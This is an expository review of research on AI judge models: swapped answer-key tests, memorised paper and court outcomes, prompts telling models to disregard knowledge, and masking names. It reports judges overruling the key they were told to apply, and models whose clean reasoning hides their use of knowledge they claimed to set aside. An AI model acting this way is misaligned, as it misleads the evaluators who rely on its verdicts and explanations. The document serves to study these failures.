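Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on thirteen judges in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels facts by how quickly they change. For each question, they replaced the correct key with a false one, then had GPT-4o write two answers, one matching the correct key and one matching the false key. For the question of what Iceland is made up of, for example,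 the false key was glaciers.

| Key | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Volcanoes | Correct |
| Volcanoes | Glaciers | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Glaciers | Correct |
| Glaciers | Volcanoes | Incorrect |

The last two verdicts are right only in the sense that the judge's task is to compare the answer with the key. ACC is the share of right verdicts across both answers, and the accuracy gap is:

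gap = ACC with the original key − ACC with the swapped key

The false keys came from two main sources. A random swap used an answer of the same type from another question in the same set, so a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The table gives the results for all thirteen judges on the same test. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted the two answers when the key was false.

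| Judge | Original key | Swapped key | Gap | Accepted the answer matching the false key | Accepted the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 48.0 | 40.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 41.1 | 25.6% | 12.5% |
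| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 42.3 | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 49.3 | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 44.3 | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 94.4% | 25.4% |

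GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected almost every answer, not because it guessed. Half of the answers deserved rejection, so a judge that rejected them all would score 50%. Qwen-2.5-72B instead accepted the true answer 76.9% of the time, even though the key contradicted it. On a real benchmark with a few unusual keys, rejecting almost everything would lower every system's score on those questions, while accepting answers that contradict the key would favour systems whose answers agree with the judge's own.

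The reasoning versions of both Qwen-3 models nearly always accepted an answer that matched the false key, while the ordinary versions rarely did. The reasoning versions' remaining errors came mostly from accepting the true answer as well, and the smaller model did this so often that its gap barely shrank. Larger size alone did not reduce the gap, which grew with size among the three Qwen-2.5 judges.

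SciQ was the hardest set for most judges. GPT-4o's gap with random swaps was 37.3 points on NQ-Open, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA, while GPT-5's never exceeded 2.8. Plausible false keys produced smaller gaps, between 8.4 and 22.0 points for GPT-4o.

### Whether the judge's beliefs are the cause

Judges can follow an altered key when they agree with it. To test whether any altered key confuses a judge, even one that matches what the judge knows, Lee and colleagues picked questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original key and made the judge's answer the new key. On NQ-Open, the gap almost vanished.

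This control is less conclusive than it seems. On these questions, the original key is the one that contradicts the judge. If judges always followed their own beliefs over the key, they should have done worse with the original key, and the gap should have been negative. A gap near zero suggests that they deferred to both keys. Their beliefs on these questions may have been weak, since they had answered most of them wrongly.

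The judges' explanations are more direct evidence. Asking GPT-4o to reason before grading turned some of its right verdicts into wrong ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 such cases and found that GPT-4o had overruled the key from its own knowledge in all of them. In one, the false key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o replied that it should be Shere Khan and marked the matching answer incorrect. (Stronger instructions narrowed GPT-4o's gap but did not close it.)

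When the researchers made a false answer by replacing a person's name, every judge had a larger gap if the new name was very famous than if it was obscure. A judge probably has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but it may have none that would rule out an obscure person.

Stable facts produced larger gaps than fast-changing ones. This is partly reassuring, because judges seem fairly likely to follow a surprising answer key when the fact has changed since their training, which is when evaluators most need them to.

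The swapped-reference test measures how far a judge's stored knowledge overrides the answer key, wherever the judge acquired that knowledge. A model could learn about Iceland's volcanoes from SciQ or from any geography book, so these results don't show that a judge had memorised the benchmark. They also can't be used to predict whether removing SciQ from the training data would help.

### Whether a judge should reject a false key

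One of the random swaps gives 126 as the number of University of California campuses, when there are 10. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's job is to apply the key it receives, even if rejecting 126 might seem right. They say a false key is a controlled way to test whether the judge does this.

But real answer keys contain errors. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with a strict matching program that graded the same mathematics answers. A human check of the answers that GPT-5.5 accepted and the program rejected found 18 correct answers that the program had failed to match, 6 faulty keys and 10 cases where GPT-5.5 was too lenient. A judge that defers to an incomplete key repeats the key's mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines 26 factually correct answers that a benchmark had marked wrong. Judges that saw only the key gave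 these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

In ordinary grading, a judge may seldom overrule its answer key. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a manual check of 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts that found one error. The judge had ignored the key and used its own knowledge to accept an answer that was right under another reading of an ambiguous question. A judge can also disagree with the key on better grounds than memory. In an example from *Locomo-Plus* (2026), two human graders followed a faulty key, while the judge model correctly relied on a date in the conversation.

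The objection is persuasive for absurd keys but less so for plausible ones. With plausible false keys on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Overruling the key also improves the grading only when the judge is right and the key is wrong. GPT-4o's own answer differed from the original key on 96 of the 1,000 SciQ questions. If the key were wrong on 20 of those and right on the other 76, a judge that always used its own answer would correct the grading on 20 questions and spoil it on 76. The judge would do better to grade by the key and separately report any suspected error for a person to check.

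Errors do more damage when they concentrate in one category. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) used judges' verdicts as rewards to train small models to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge wrongly rewarded an incorrect answer, the model memorised it for that one question. But one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%. Neither accuracy nor the overall abstention rate revealed the problem.

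### Whether stronger judges are more affected

GPT-5's small gap suggests that the problem is fading, but Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that more capable models may make it worse. In their small direct test of a judge, GPT-4o and human annotators graded the same 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one disagreement, GPT-4o gave no credit to an answer that followed a passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil for toothache.

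The argument about stronger models rests on GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested on answering questions, not grading. When they told it to answer only from a passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages that contradicted its beliefs than with passages that agreed with them, the largest drop among the six models tested. When they told it to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one. Sun and colleagues cite this second drop as a warning about judges, but it shows GPT-5.2 relying too much on its prompt, while a judge that overrules its answer key relies on its prompt too little.

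The two studies measure different things, so their results don't conflict. Lee and colleagues' judges compared a short answer with a short key. In the other study, GPT-5.2 had to work out an answer from a passage, explain it and choose among four options. That may be closer to a judge's task of checking a report against a long source document, so GPT-5's good result on short answers may not hold for that task.

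How often a judge overrules its key also depends on how often the two disagree:

share of keys overruled = share of keys that contradict the judge × share of those that it overrules

A more knowledgeable judge should disagree with fewer accurate keys and more faulty ones. Lee and colleagues used only false keys that every judge disbelieved, so their results help estimate the last term but not how often judges disagree with keys in practice.

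The wording of the prompt also affects how much a model relies on what it already knows. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models news-style passages containing false answers. When the prompt let GPT-5.1 give whichever answer it believed, it adopted the false one for 42.7% of questions about events before its knowledge cutoff and 92.0% of questions about later events. When the prompt told it to check the passage and then answer from it, the rate for events before the cutoff rose to 74.8%. Studies that give different instructions about which source to follow can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

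Judges that grade answers about images may need separate tests. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models false statements about well-known people, buildings and artworks. Most of the models relied on memory more often when given a picture of the subject than when given its name. For the locations of buildings, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 83% of the time with a picture and 2% with a name. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed almost no such difference.

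None of these studies repeats the swapped-reference test on a judge from late 2026. The most relevant evidence on recent models comes from peer review, where the judge has no answer key but may know what happened to the paper.

### Papers with known decisions

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested what models knew about papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its decisions. From the title alone, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 papers from the 2026 conference. It named the first author of 27 of them, always correctly, and recognised none of 20 invented titles. The older Claude Opus 4.6 recognised only one of the 60.

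Yet Opus 4.6 was the model that accepted more papers than expected when it claimed to recognise them. In its reviews of 39 papers from the 2026 conference, it said 11 times that it recognised the paper, and it accepted all 11. Its acceptance rates on similar papers predicted about five. Opus 5.5 said it recognised the paper in 14 reviews and accepted five, exactly as predicted.

Opus 4.6 was probably not remembering decisions. The conference had rejected three of the 11 papers, and a fourth had been withdrawn. Opus 4.6 also claimed to recognise 19 submissions to the 2027 conference that had first appeared online three to nine months after the model's release, and it rated 15 of them favourably. Apparent familiarity may have raised its ratings, or a favourable view of a paper may have made the paper seem familiar. Either way, an evaluator could not have used its claims of recognition to measure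 exposure.

The result for Opus 5.5 is encouraging, but it is based on few papers, and shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Guo cites a study by Konan and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 predicted decisions no better for papers it recognised than for others.

The two versions also differ greatly for reasons other than memory. On 183 papers still under review, whose decisions neither version could have memorised, Opus 4.6 rated 62% favourably and Opus 5.5 rated 10% favourably.

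Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, show how to test whether memory explains a judge's success. GPT-4o scored papers from finance conferences held in 2024, and higher scores predicted publication in a leading finance journal within two years. All of those publications appeared after GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff. Because news of a likely acceptance might still have leaked, the researchers also gave GPT-4o each paper's title and authors in a separate conversation and asked whether the paper had been published. It said it didn't know for 90% of them. Its claims that a paper had been published were usually guesses, and it made them more often about unpublished papers. Allowing for these claims reduced the coefficient linking scores to publication only from 0.495 to 0.466.

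The researchers repeated the study with GPT-5, whose cutoff of September 2024 came after some of the publications. GPT-5 correctly named the journal for four papers, and the researchers excluded the two that had reached a journal or appeared online before the cutoff. These checks would still miss a model's vague impression that a paper had attracted a lot of attention.

### Court cases

The text of a court judgment can reveal the outcome to an AI judge that has never encountered the case. Courts write their judgments after deciding, and they may word even the summary of the facts to support the decision.

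In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured this problem using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A model read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, then predicted whether the claim had won, lost or ended some other way. The summaries were meant to leave out the outcome, but legal experts found clues to it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

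The best models had a macro F1 of about 62 out of 100, compared with about 51 for legal experts who saw the same text. Nearly all of the trained models did better on the claims with clues. The researchers then looked for the clues among the 5,000 three-word phrases that a simple model relied on. DeepSeek, a language model, flagged 200 of these phrases that might give away the outcome, such as "claimant failed to".

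| Phrases available to the model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| Flagged phrases removed after training | 60.9 |
| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.6 |

A model using only the flagged phrases outperformed the experts, but a model trained without them did almost as well as the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that the rest of the text contains useful evidence about the outcome. That is plausible, but the flagging was unreliable. On a sample of 30 phrases, DeepSeek agreed with one legal reviewer 67% of the time and with the other 53%. Removing the flagged phrases therefore probably left some real clues in the text, and may also have removed legitimate evidence. For example, the flagged phrase "unauthorised deduction from" appears to describe a type of claim.

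Memory of the cases cannot explain these four results. The simple model learned only from the training claims, and the researchers never split the claims from one judgment between training and testing. DeepSeek, which also predicted outcomes, might have seen some of the judgments in pretraining. Watson and colleagues name this as a separate threat but did not test for it. Removing the giveaway phrases would not solve this problem, because a judge could still recognise a case from its facts.

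In early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues found that models had memorised well-known cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They therefore tested GPT-5.4 on cases published from April 2025 onwards. With three prompts, it predicted the ruling correctly in 77% to 82% of 22 cases, while always predicting a violation would have been right in 77%. The sample is too small to show that GPT-5.4 cannot forecast rulings, and the model could have seen some of them because its cutoff is August 2025. Still, high accuracy on famous older cases would be poor evidence of legal skill. Models don't always rely on their memory of a case, though. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), strong models could often identify a holding from its citation alone, yet hiding names and citations lowered their scores by at most 5.7 points.

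An evaluator needs to vary both clues in the text and memory to separate their effects. Documents filed before the decision contain no clues to the outcome, but an AI judge may remember how the case ended. It can't remember the outcome of a case decided after its release, but the text of the judgment may still reveal it. Only documents filed before the decision, in cases decided after the AI judge's release, avoid both problems, and these are rarely public.

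None of these legal studies tests whether knowing who won makes the winner's brief look better. Suppose an AI judge scores winning briefs 0.9 points higher than losing ones in cases decided before its release, but only 0.4 points higher in similar cases decided afterwards. If the quality gap between winning and losing briefs is the same in both groups, the 0.5-point difference estimates how much knowing the outcome raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

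## Telling the judge to disregard what it knows

An evaluator who suspects that a judge remembers a case can tell it in the prompt to disregard that knowledge. The instruction takes only a sentence and can be used with any commercial model. Courts rely on the same remedy, but plain instructions to jurors have mostly failed. Models might do better, because developers train them to follow instructions and they may not share jurors' resentment at being told what to ignore.

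A judge told to disregard what it knows must simulate ignorance by behaving as if it had never learned it. The most thorough test of this comes from forecasting, where suspiciously good predictions suggest that a model is still using the knowledge it was told to disregard.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 resolved before the models' earliest knowledge cutoff, so every model could have learned the answers. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff. The models answered both sets with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023.

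The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction produced something like real ignorance, the models should have scored about the same on both sets.

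The models did much better on the events they could have learned about, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. It closed 91% of the gap in business, leaving 0.010, but 33% in politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Those figures imply starting gaps of about 0.11 and 0.17. Li and colleagues did not measure coverage, but they suggest that outcomes such as election results are harder for models to disregard because so many people write about them. If they are right, telling a judge to disregard what it knows will work least well for the most famous systems and cases.

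### Whether the newer questions were harder

A gap could also appear because the newer questions were harder. If a model is told to forecast as if it were January 2023, an event in 2025 is further away than one in 2023, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might forecast it less accurately.

The best answer to this objection comes from comparing two models on the same questions, all of which resolved in the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, could not have known the outcomes and scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of the year, could have known them and scored better, at 0.136. Forecasting skill alone doesn't explain the gap, because DeepSeek scored worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 to 0.21) on later questions whose outcomes neither model could have known. Each model's scores also became sharply worse at its own cutoff, not at a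 shared date.

Human forecasters found the two sets about equally difficult, scoring 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The 0.011 difference is far smaller than the models' average gaps under the instruction, which ranged from 0.064 to 0.097 depending on the type of model and prompt. The two-model comparison covers only one quarter, and the models differ in more than their cutoffs. But combined with the human scores and the jumps at each cutoff, the comparison makes leaked knowledge a much better explanation for the gaps than question difficulty.

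### Facts and their consequences

An instruction to disregard later knowledge seems to work better when the question asks for a fact directly than when the fact only affects the answer. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told models to adopt an earlier cutoff and counted how often their answers changed to fit. The instruction succeeded about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly for something that had changed, such as who the US president is. It succeeded only about 19.2% of the time when the answer depended on a later event that the question didn't mention. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as scheduled, but the pandemic delayed them until 2021.

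Most judging resembles the Olympics question. An evaluator asks the judge to score a transcript, and the system's reputation influences the score even though the evaluator never asked about it.

Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 never exceeded about 20%. This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, in which reasoning models had larger gaps than other models. But the Olympics question offered only two answers, so a model that knows the Games took place in 2021 can use that knowledge to imitate ignorance by choosing the other answer. This doesn't help with a score out of ten, because a judge that knows a system's reputation has no simple way to work out what score it would have given without that knowledge.

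Better wording helps somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 39.0% to 58.6%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up events after the cutoff. GPT-4o's starting rate was far higher than in the earlier study, but Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without the cutoff instruction.

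### Telling a judge to follow the answer key

The swapped-reference test, which gives a judge a false answer key, tests instructions to judges more directly. Lee and colleagues used it to try several prompts on GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points, which would be 0 for a judge that always followed the key.

| Prompt | SciQ, random false key | SciQ, plausible false key | PopQA, random false key | PopQA, plausible false key |
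|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Firmer instruction to use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Across all four question sets in the study, the firmer instruction reduced the gap by 30% to 40% when the false key was a random swap, but by only 5% to 14% when the false key was plausible. The instruction therefore helped less with plausible errors, which real answer keys are more likely to contain than absurd ones.

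Step-by-step reasoning had nearly the opposite effect. It narrowed the gap for plausible keys on all four sets and widened it for random keys on three. Writing out its reasoning may help a judge compare an answer with a plausible key, but GPT-4o also used it to overrule absurd keys. A majority vote over several reasoned verdicts did not fix this, because voting removes random errors but not a tendency that all the verdicts share.

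Ordinary differences in prompt wording can affect the gap more than a deliberate remedy does. For random keys on SciQ, another grading prompt from earlier research produced a gap of 74.3 points, 25.6 points wider than the standard prompt did. The firmer instruction narrowed the standard prompt's gap by only 14.6 points.

The firmer instruction at least gave the judge something definite to rely on, which an instruction to ignore a system's reputation does not.

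### Denying knowledge while using it

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that play survey respondents. They paired obscure real products and organisations with invented ones that had similar names. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a dietary supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". The prompt described a person and stated that this person had never heard of the item. In a separate check on 24 real items, two models each answered 96 questions about whether the person knew the item, and neither ever claimed the person did.

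Five models rated real items with favourable records an average of 0.32 points higher than their invented twins on a 7-point scale. The difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 points between models, and 72 of the 88 items with favourable records scored higher than their twins.

For items with unfavourable records, the average difference was only 0.08 points, but this combined opposite effects. When the question was about something close to the item's known hazard, such as the safety of a household chemical, models rated the real item 0.36 points lower than its twin. When the question was less direct, such as whether the person would buy from a company, they rated it 0.44 points higher, so a real but disreputable company did better than one that didn't exist. A judge told to ignore what it knows about an AI system might similarly stop penalising the system's bad record but still favour it for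 being familiar.

Some of the 0.32 may not come from knowledge of the item, because a real name can give useful clues even to someone who doesn't know the item. For example, a person who has never heard of psyllium still knows what a husk is, whereas "humb" means nothing. The effect is also modest compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between favourable and unfavourable items when the models played experts who could use what they knew. The instruction may well have suppressed most of the models' knowledge, but the ratings suggest that some remained, which the models' denials did not reveal.

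### Why clean reasoning is not proof

A judge's reasoning may not reveal its use of leaked knowledge. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check reasoning traces for references to anything after the pretended cutoff. The check was reasonably reliable, agreeing with human annotators on 94% of a sample of 36 traces. When models were told to reason under the cutoff instruction, 98.8% of traces from reasoning models and 98.2% of traces from other models contained no such reference. Yet the reasoning models had the larger gap in forecasting scores, 0.097 against 0.067. When prompts asked for a direct answer, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.064.

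Li and colleagues think that training reasoning models to give both correct answers and compliant explanations teaches them to justify answers they already know. They did not test this, and their three reasoning models may instead have remembered more outcomes than the other six models.

One of their examples illustrates how a clean trace can hide a leak. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that such ceasefires are rare and suggested a rough starting point of 10% to 20%, then forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire. The model may have gone below its starting point because it knew the outcome, but a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could also have chosen 4%. The stated reasons fit a range of forecasts, and knowledge of the outcome can influence the choice within that range. A judge's explanation leaves similar room,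 since "Clear, but lacking depth" could accompany a 6 or an 8.

An explicit leak is more informative because it shows that the instruction failed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, it gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications it was supposed to disregard. The absence of such a leak does not show that the instruction worked.

The same problem appears when the irrelevant information is in the prompt. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labels answers as the work of a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or dates them to 1950 or 2025. It finds that the labels change the judges' verdicts, but the judges don't acknowledge them in their explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the test to labels such as the author's age, gender and education.

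Tapwal and colleagues propose making the judge commit to its evidence before it scores or ranks anything. This should make it harder to invent reasons for a verdict afterwards. But a judge that is already biased may choose evidence that fits its bias, much as jurors who have seen publicity about a case interpret testimony in favour of one side.

### A model that ignored sympathy

The most encouraging evidence comes from a legal experiment in which a model ignored irrelevant information that influenced human judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a model to repeat a study in which 31 US federal judges decided a war crimes appeal. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who mocked the tribunal. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant's later conduct had no legal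 bearing, but the human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. Its decisions followed the precedent, and sympathy had no statistically significant effect. When the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the human judges did. None of the human judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so their explanations were no better than a model's at revealing that influence.

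However, nobody told GPT-4o to disregard sympathy. The experiment shows that sympathy did not influence the model in the first place, but it does not show that an instruction can remove an existing influence. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o has absorbed the official account of judging, in which judges apply rules and ignore everything else. There is no equally familiar rule that a judge model should ignore an AI company's reputation.

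The result also depended on the role in the prompt. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, sympathy did affect its answers. In another version, they told it to take sympathy into account, and it still showed no sympathy effect but stopped responding significantly to the precedent. An instruction about one factor can therefore change how a model uses another, so an evaluator who tells an AI judge to ignore reputation should check that it still responds to quality.

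Posner and Saran ran four newer models that could read all the documents in full, each at two settings for randomness. Sympathy had an effect in four of these eight runs, and in one of the four it made the model harsher towards the sympathetic defendant. They suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it had read summaries of the longest documents. This is doubtful, because the details about the defendant were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read unaltered, and because it responded to those details when playing a scholar.

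### Simulated jurors

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) found more signs of irrelevant influence when models played jurors. Twenty models decided 500 invented criminal cases as jurors with different backgrounds and political views, with and without a statement from the defendant. Most models were more lenient after the statement when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. But some of this bias may be accurate role-play, since Wu assigned the jurors' political views. The study did not test telling the models to disregard anything.

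Adding the statement left the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Wu compares this to research finding that most human jurors stick with their first impression. The similarity may be superficial. Jurors form an impression and then hear more evidence, but these models produced separate verdicts with and without the statement, so a model that read the statement had no earlier verdict to stick with. The statement may also have been weak compared with the other evidence. Changing the order of the same material would better test whether first impressions persist.

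### Information on the page and information in the weights

It seems plausible that a model can ignore something in its prompt more easily than something it has learned. An instruction can point to a particular sentence in the prompt, but what a model learned about a system may come from thousands of documents and affect many of its judgments. GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy and the leaks in forecasting fit this idea.

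Judges can also find it hard to ignore information in the prompt. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved to a new system. But it had also read a false note from an earlier screening and treated it as expert opinion. It gave the work a failing score of 0.70, while a judge that made the same check without the note gave it 0.99. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) finds that persuasive language raises judges' scores for mathematical solutions, and that certain prompts only partly reduce the effect.

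These studies differ in their tasks, models and kinds of information, so they can't settle whether it matters if a judge learned the information in training or was given it in the prompt. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a judge on claims about an invented system and giving another copy the same claims in its prompt. They would adjust the amount of material until both copies marked the system's work down equally, say by 0.6 points, and then tell both to disregard the claims. If the penalty fell to 0.1 points for the copy with the claims in its prompt but only to 0.4 for the trained copy, learned information would be harder to ignore. Researchers should also give the instruction to an untrained copy with no claims in its prompt, in case the instruction itself changes the scores.

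## Hiding names and identifying details from the judge

To blind a judge, an evaluator removes the details that would reveal that system A produced the work. The judge keeps everything it learned about A and isn't asked to disregard any of it. Most court remedies can't work this way, because a court can't hide the defendant from the jury. After instructions, delay or deliberation, a juror who remembers the publicity still has to judge the person it was about, and a change of venue replaces the jurors.

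A forensic examiner can compare two fingerprints without knowing anything else about the case. The National Commission on Forensic Science cites studies in which a suspect's alibi swayed examiners, which can't happen if they never hear about it. Similarly, an evaluator can have a program keep the list of which system wrote what, so that the judge model sees only code numbers in place of the systems' names.

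Blinding a judge model is harder than blinding a fingerprint examiner in one respect, because an essay can contain many clues to its author, while a fingerprint contains no trace of the suspect's alibi.

### Four levels of blinding

An evaluator can remove these clues in four steps, each more costly than the last.

| What the evaluator removes | What can still identify the source | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
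| Filenames and metadata | Names in the text, and everything below | Almost none |
| Names of systems, companies, people and products | Dates, figures, topic, style | The judge may lose track of who did what |
| Dates, places and numbers | Topic, opinions, style | The judge loses evidence it may need |
| The original wording, by paraphrasing the whole text | Ideas, and the choice of what to include | The judge grades the paraphraser's prose and any new errors |

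Stripping filenames is worth doing because a filename alone can change a score. The evaluator also has to check what the surrounding software adds to the prompt. In an early run for *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, a command-line program for using Claude, quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text the account holder had written. The researchers ran nearly all of their study through a direct connection to the models instead.

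The evaluator has to replace each name with the same placeholder throughout, so that "Company 1" always means the same company. Names have to be masked in the work itself as well as in the instructions, because systems sometimes name themselves. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) notes that Gemini models may mention that Google trained them.

Paraphrasing makes no sense if the judge is supposed to grade the writing. It is safer for code than for essays, because an evaluator can test whether a rewritten program still behaves the same way, and there is no equivalent test for an essay. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, rewrote programs in a different style and confirmed that each new version gave the same results on the available test cases.

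### Masking company names in the news

Finance has the most developed tests of masking. Researchers ask language models to read old company news and predict what happened next, which may already be in the models' training data. They check the predictions against actual share prices and credit ratings to see whether a model predicts better with or without the names.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 decide whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. A simulated trading strategy bought the shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, holding each position for one day. Glasserman and Lin then replaced the company's name, and up to 20 of its products, with "Blahblahblah" and ran the strategy again.

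The headlines dated from January 2015 to September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended. Masking raised the strategy's average daily returns from 25.08 to 30.97 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for headlines collected from the web, and from 10.74 to 13.84 for Thomson Reuters headlines about large companies. The first increase was not quite statistically significant. Returns should have fallen, because masking hid the cue to what GPT-3.5 had memorized about each company's future.

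Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge about companies distracted GPT-3.5 from the headlines, and that this hurt its judgments more than memory of later events helped them. For example, given a headline that Facebook was not planning to extend European privacy law globally, GPT-3.5 called it good news for Facebook. When "Blahblahblah" replaced Facebook's name in the headline, GPT-3.5 called it bad news, and Facebook's shares did fall slightly.

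The benefit is less certain for headlines from after the training period. Masking lowered returns from 16.32 to 11.09 basis points with the web headlines and raised them from 6.07 to 12.23 with the Reuters headlines, but neither change was statistically significant. The masking was also incomplete. In one headline, it replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left "Halo Infinite", the name of a Microsoft game.

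### What masking destroys

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured how much useful information is lost when text is masked. They collected 2,488 transcripts of calls in which executives discuss company results with investors. All the calls took place after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the ratings agency S&P would downgrade each company within a year.

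The researchers masked the transcripts in two ways. One used standard software to replace names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. The other used a language model in a cycle:

1. Mask the identifying details.
2. Ask a separate model to guess the company and the date.
3. If it gets either right, paraphrase the text and ask again.
4. If it still succeeds, start again with more aggressive masking, for up to three rounds in all.

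The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini could still name the company. The last column shows how much the actual chance of a downgrade rose when the model's score rose by one standard deviation. A larger number means a more informative score.

| Version of the transcript | Company identified | Rise in downgrade probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name shown | 6.1 points |
| Placeholders | 66.88% | 4.7 points |
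| Masking and paraphrase | 9.04% | 4.9 points |
| Placeholders, but numbers and dates kept | Not reported | 5.8 points |
| Placeholders, but companies and people kept | Not reported | 5.8 points |

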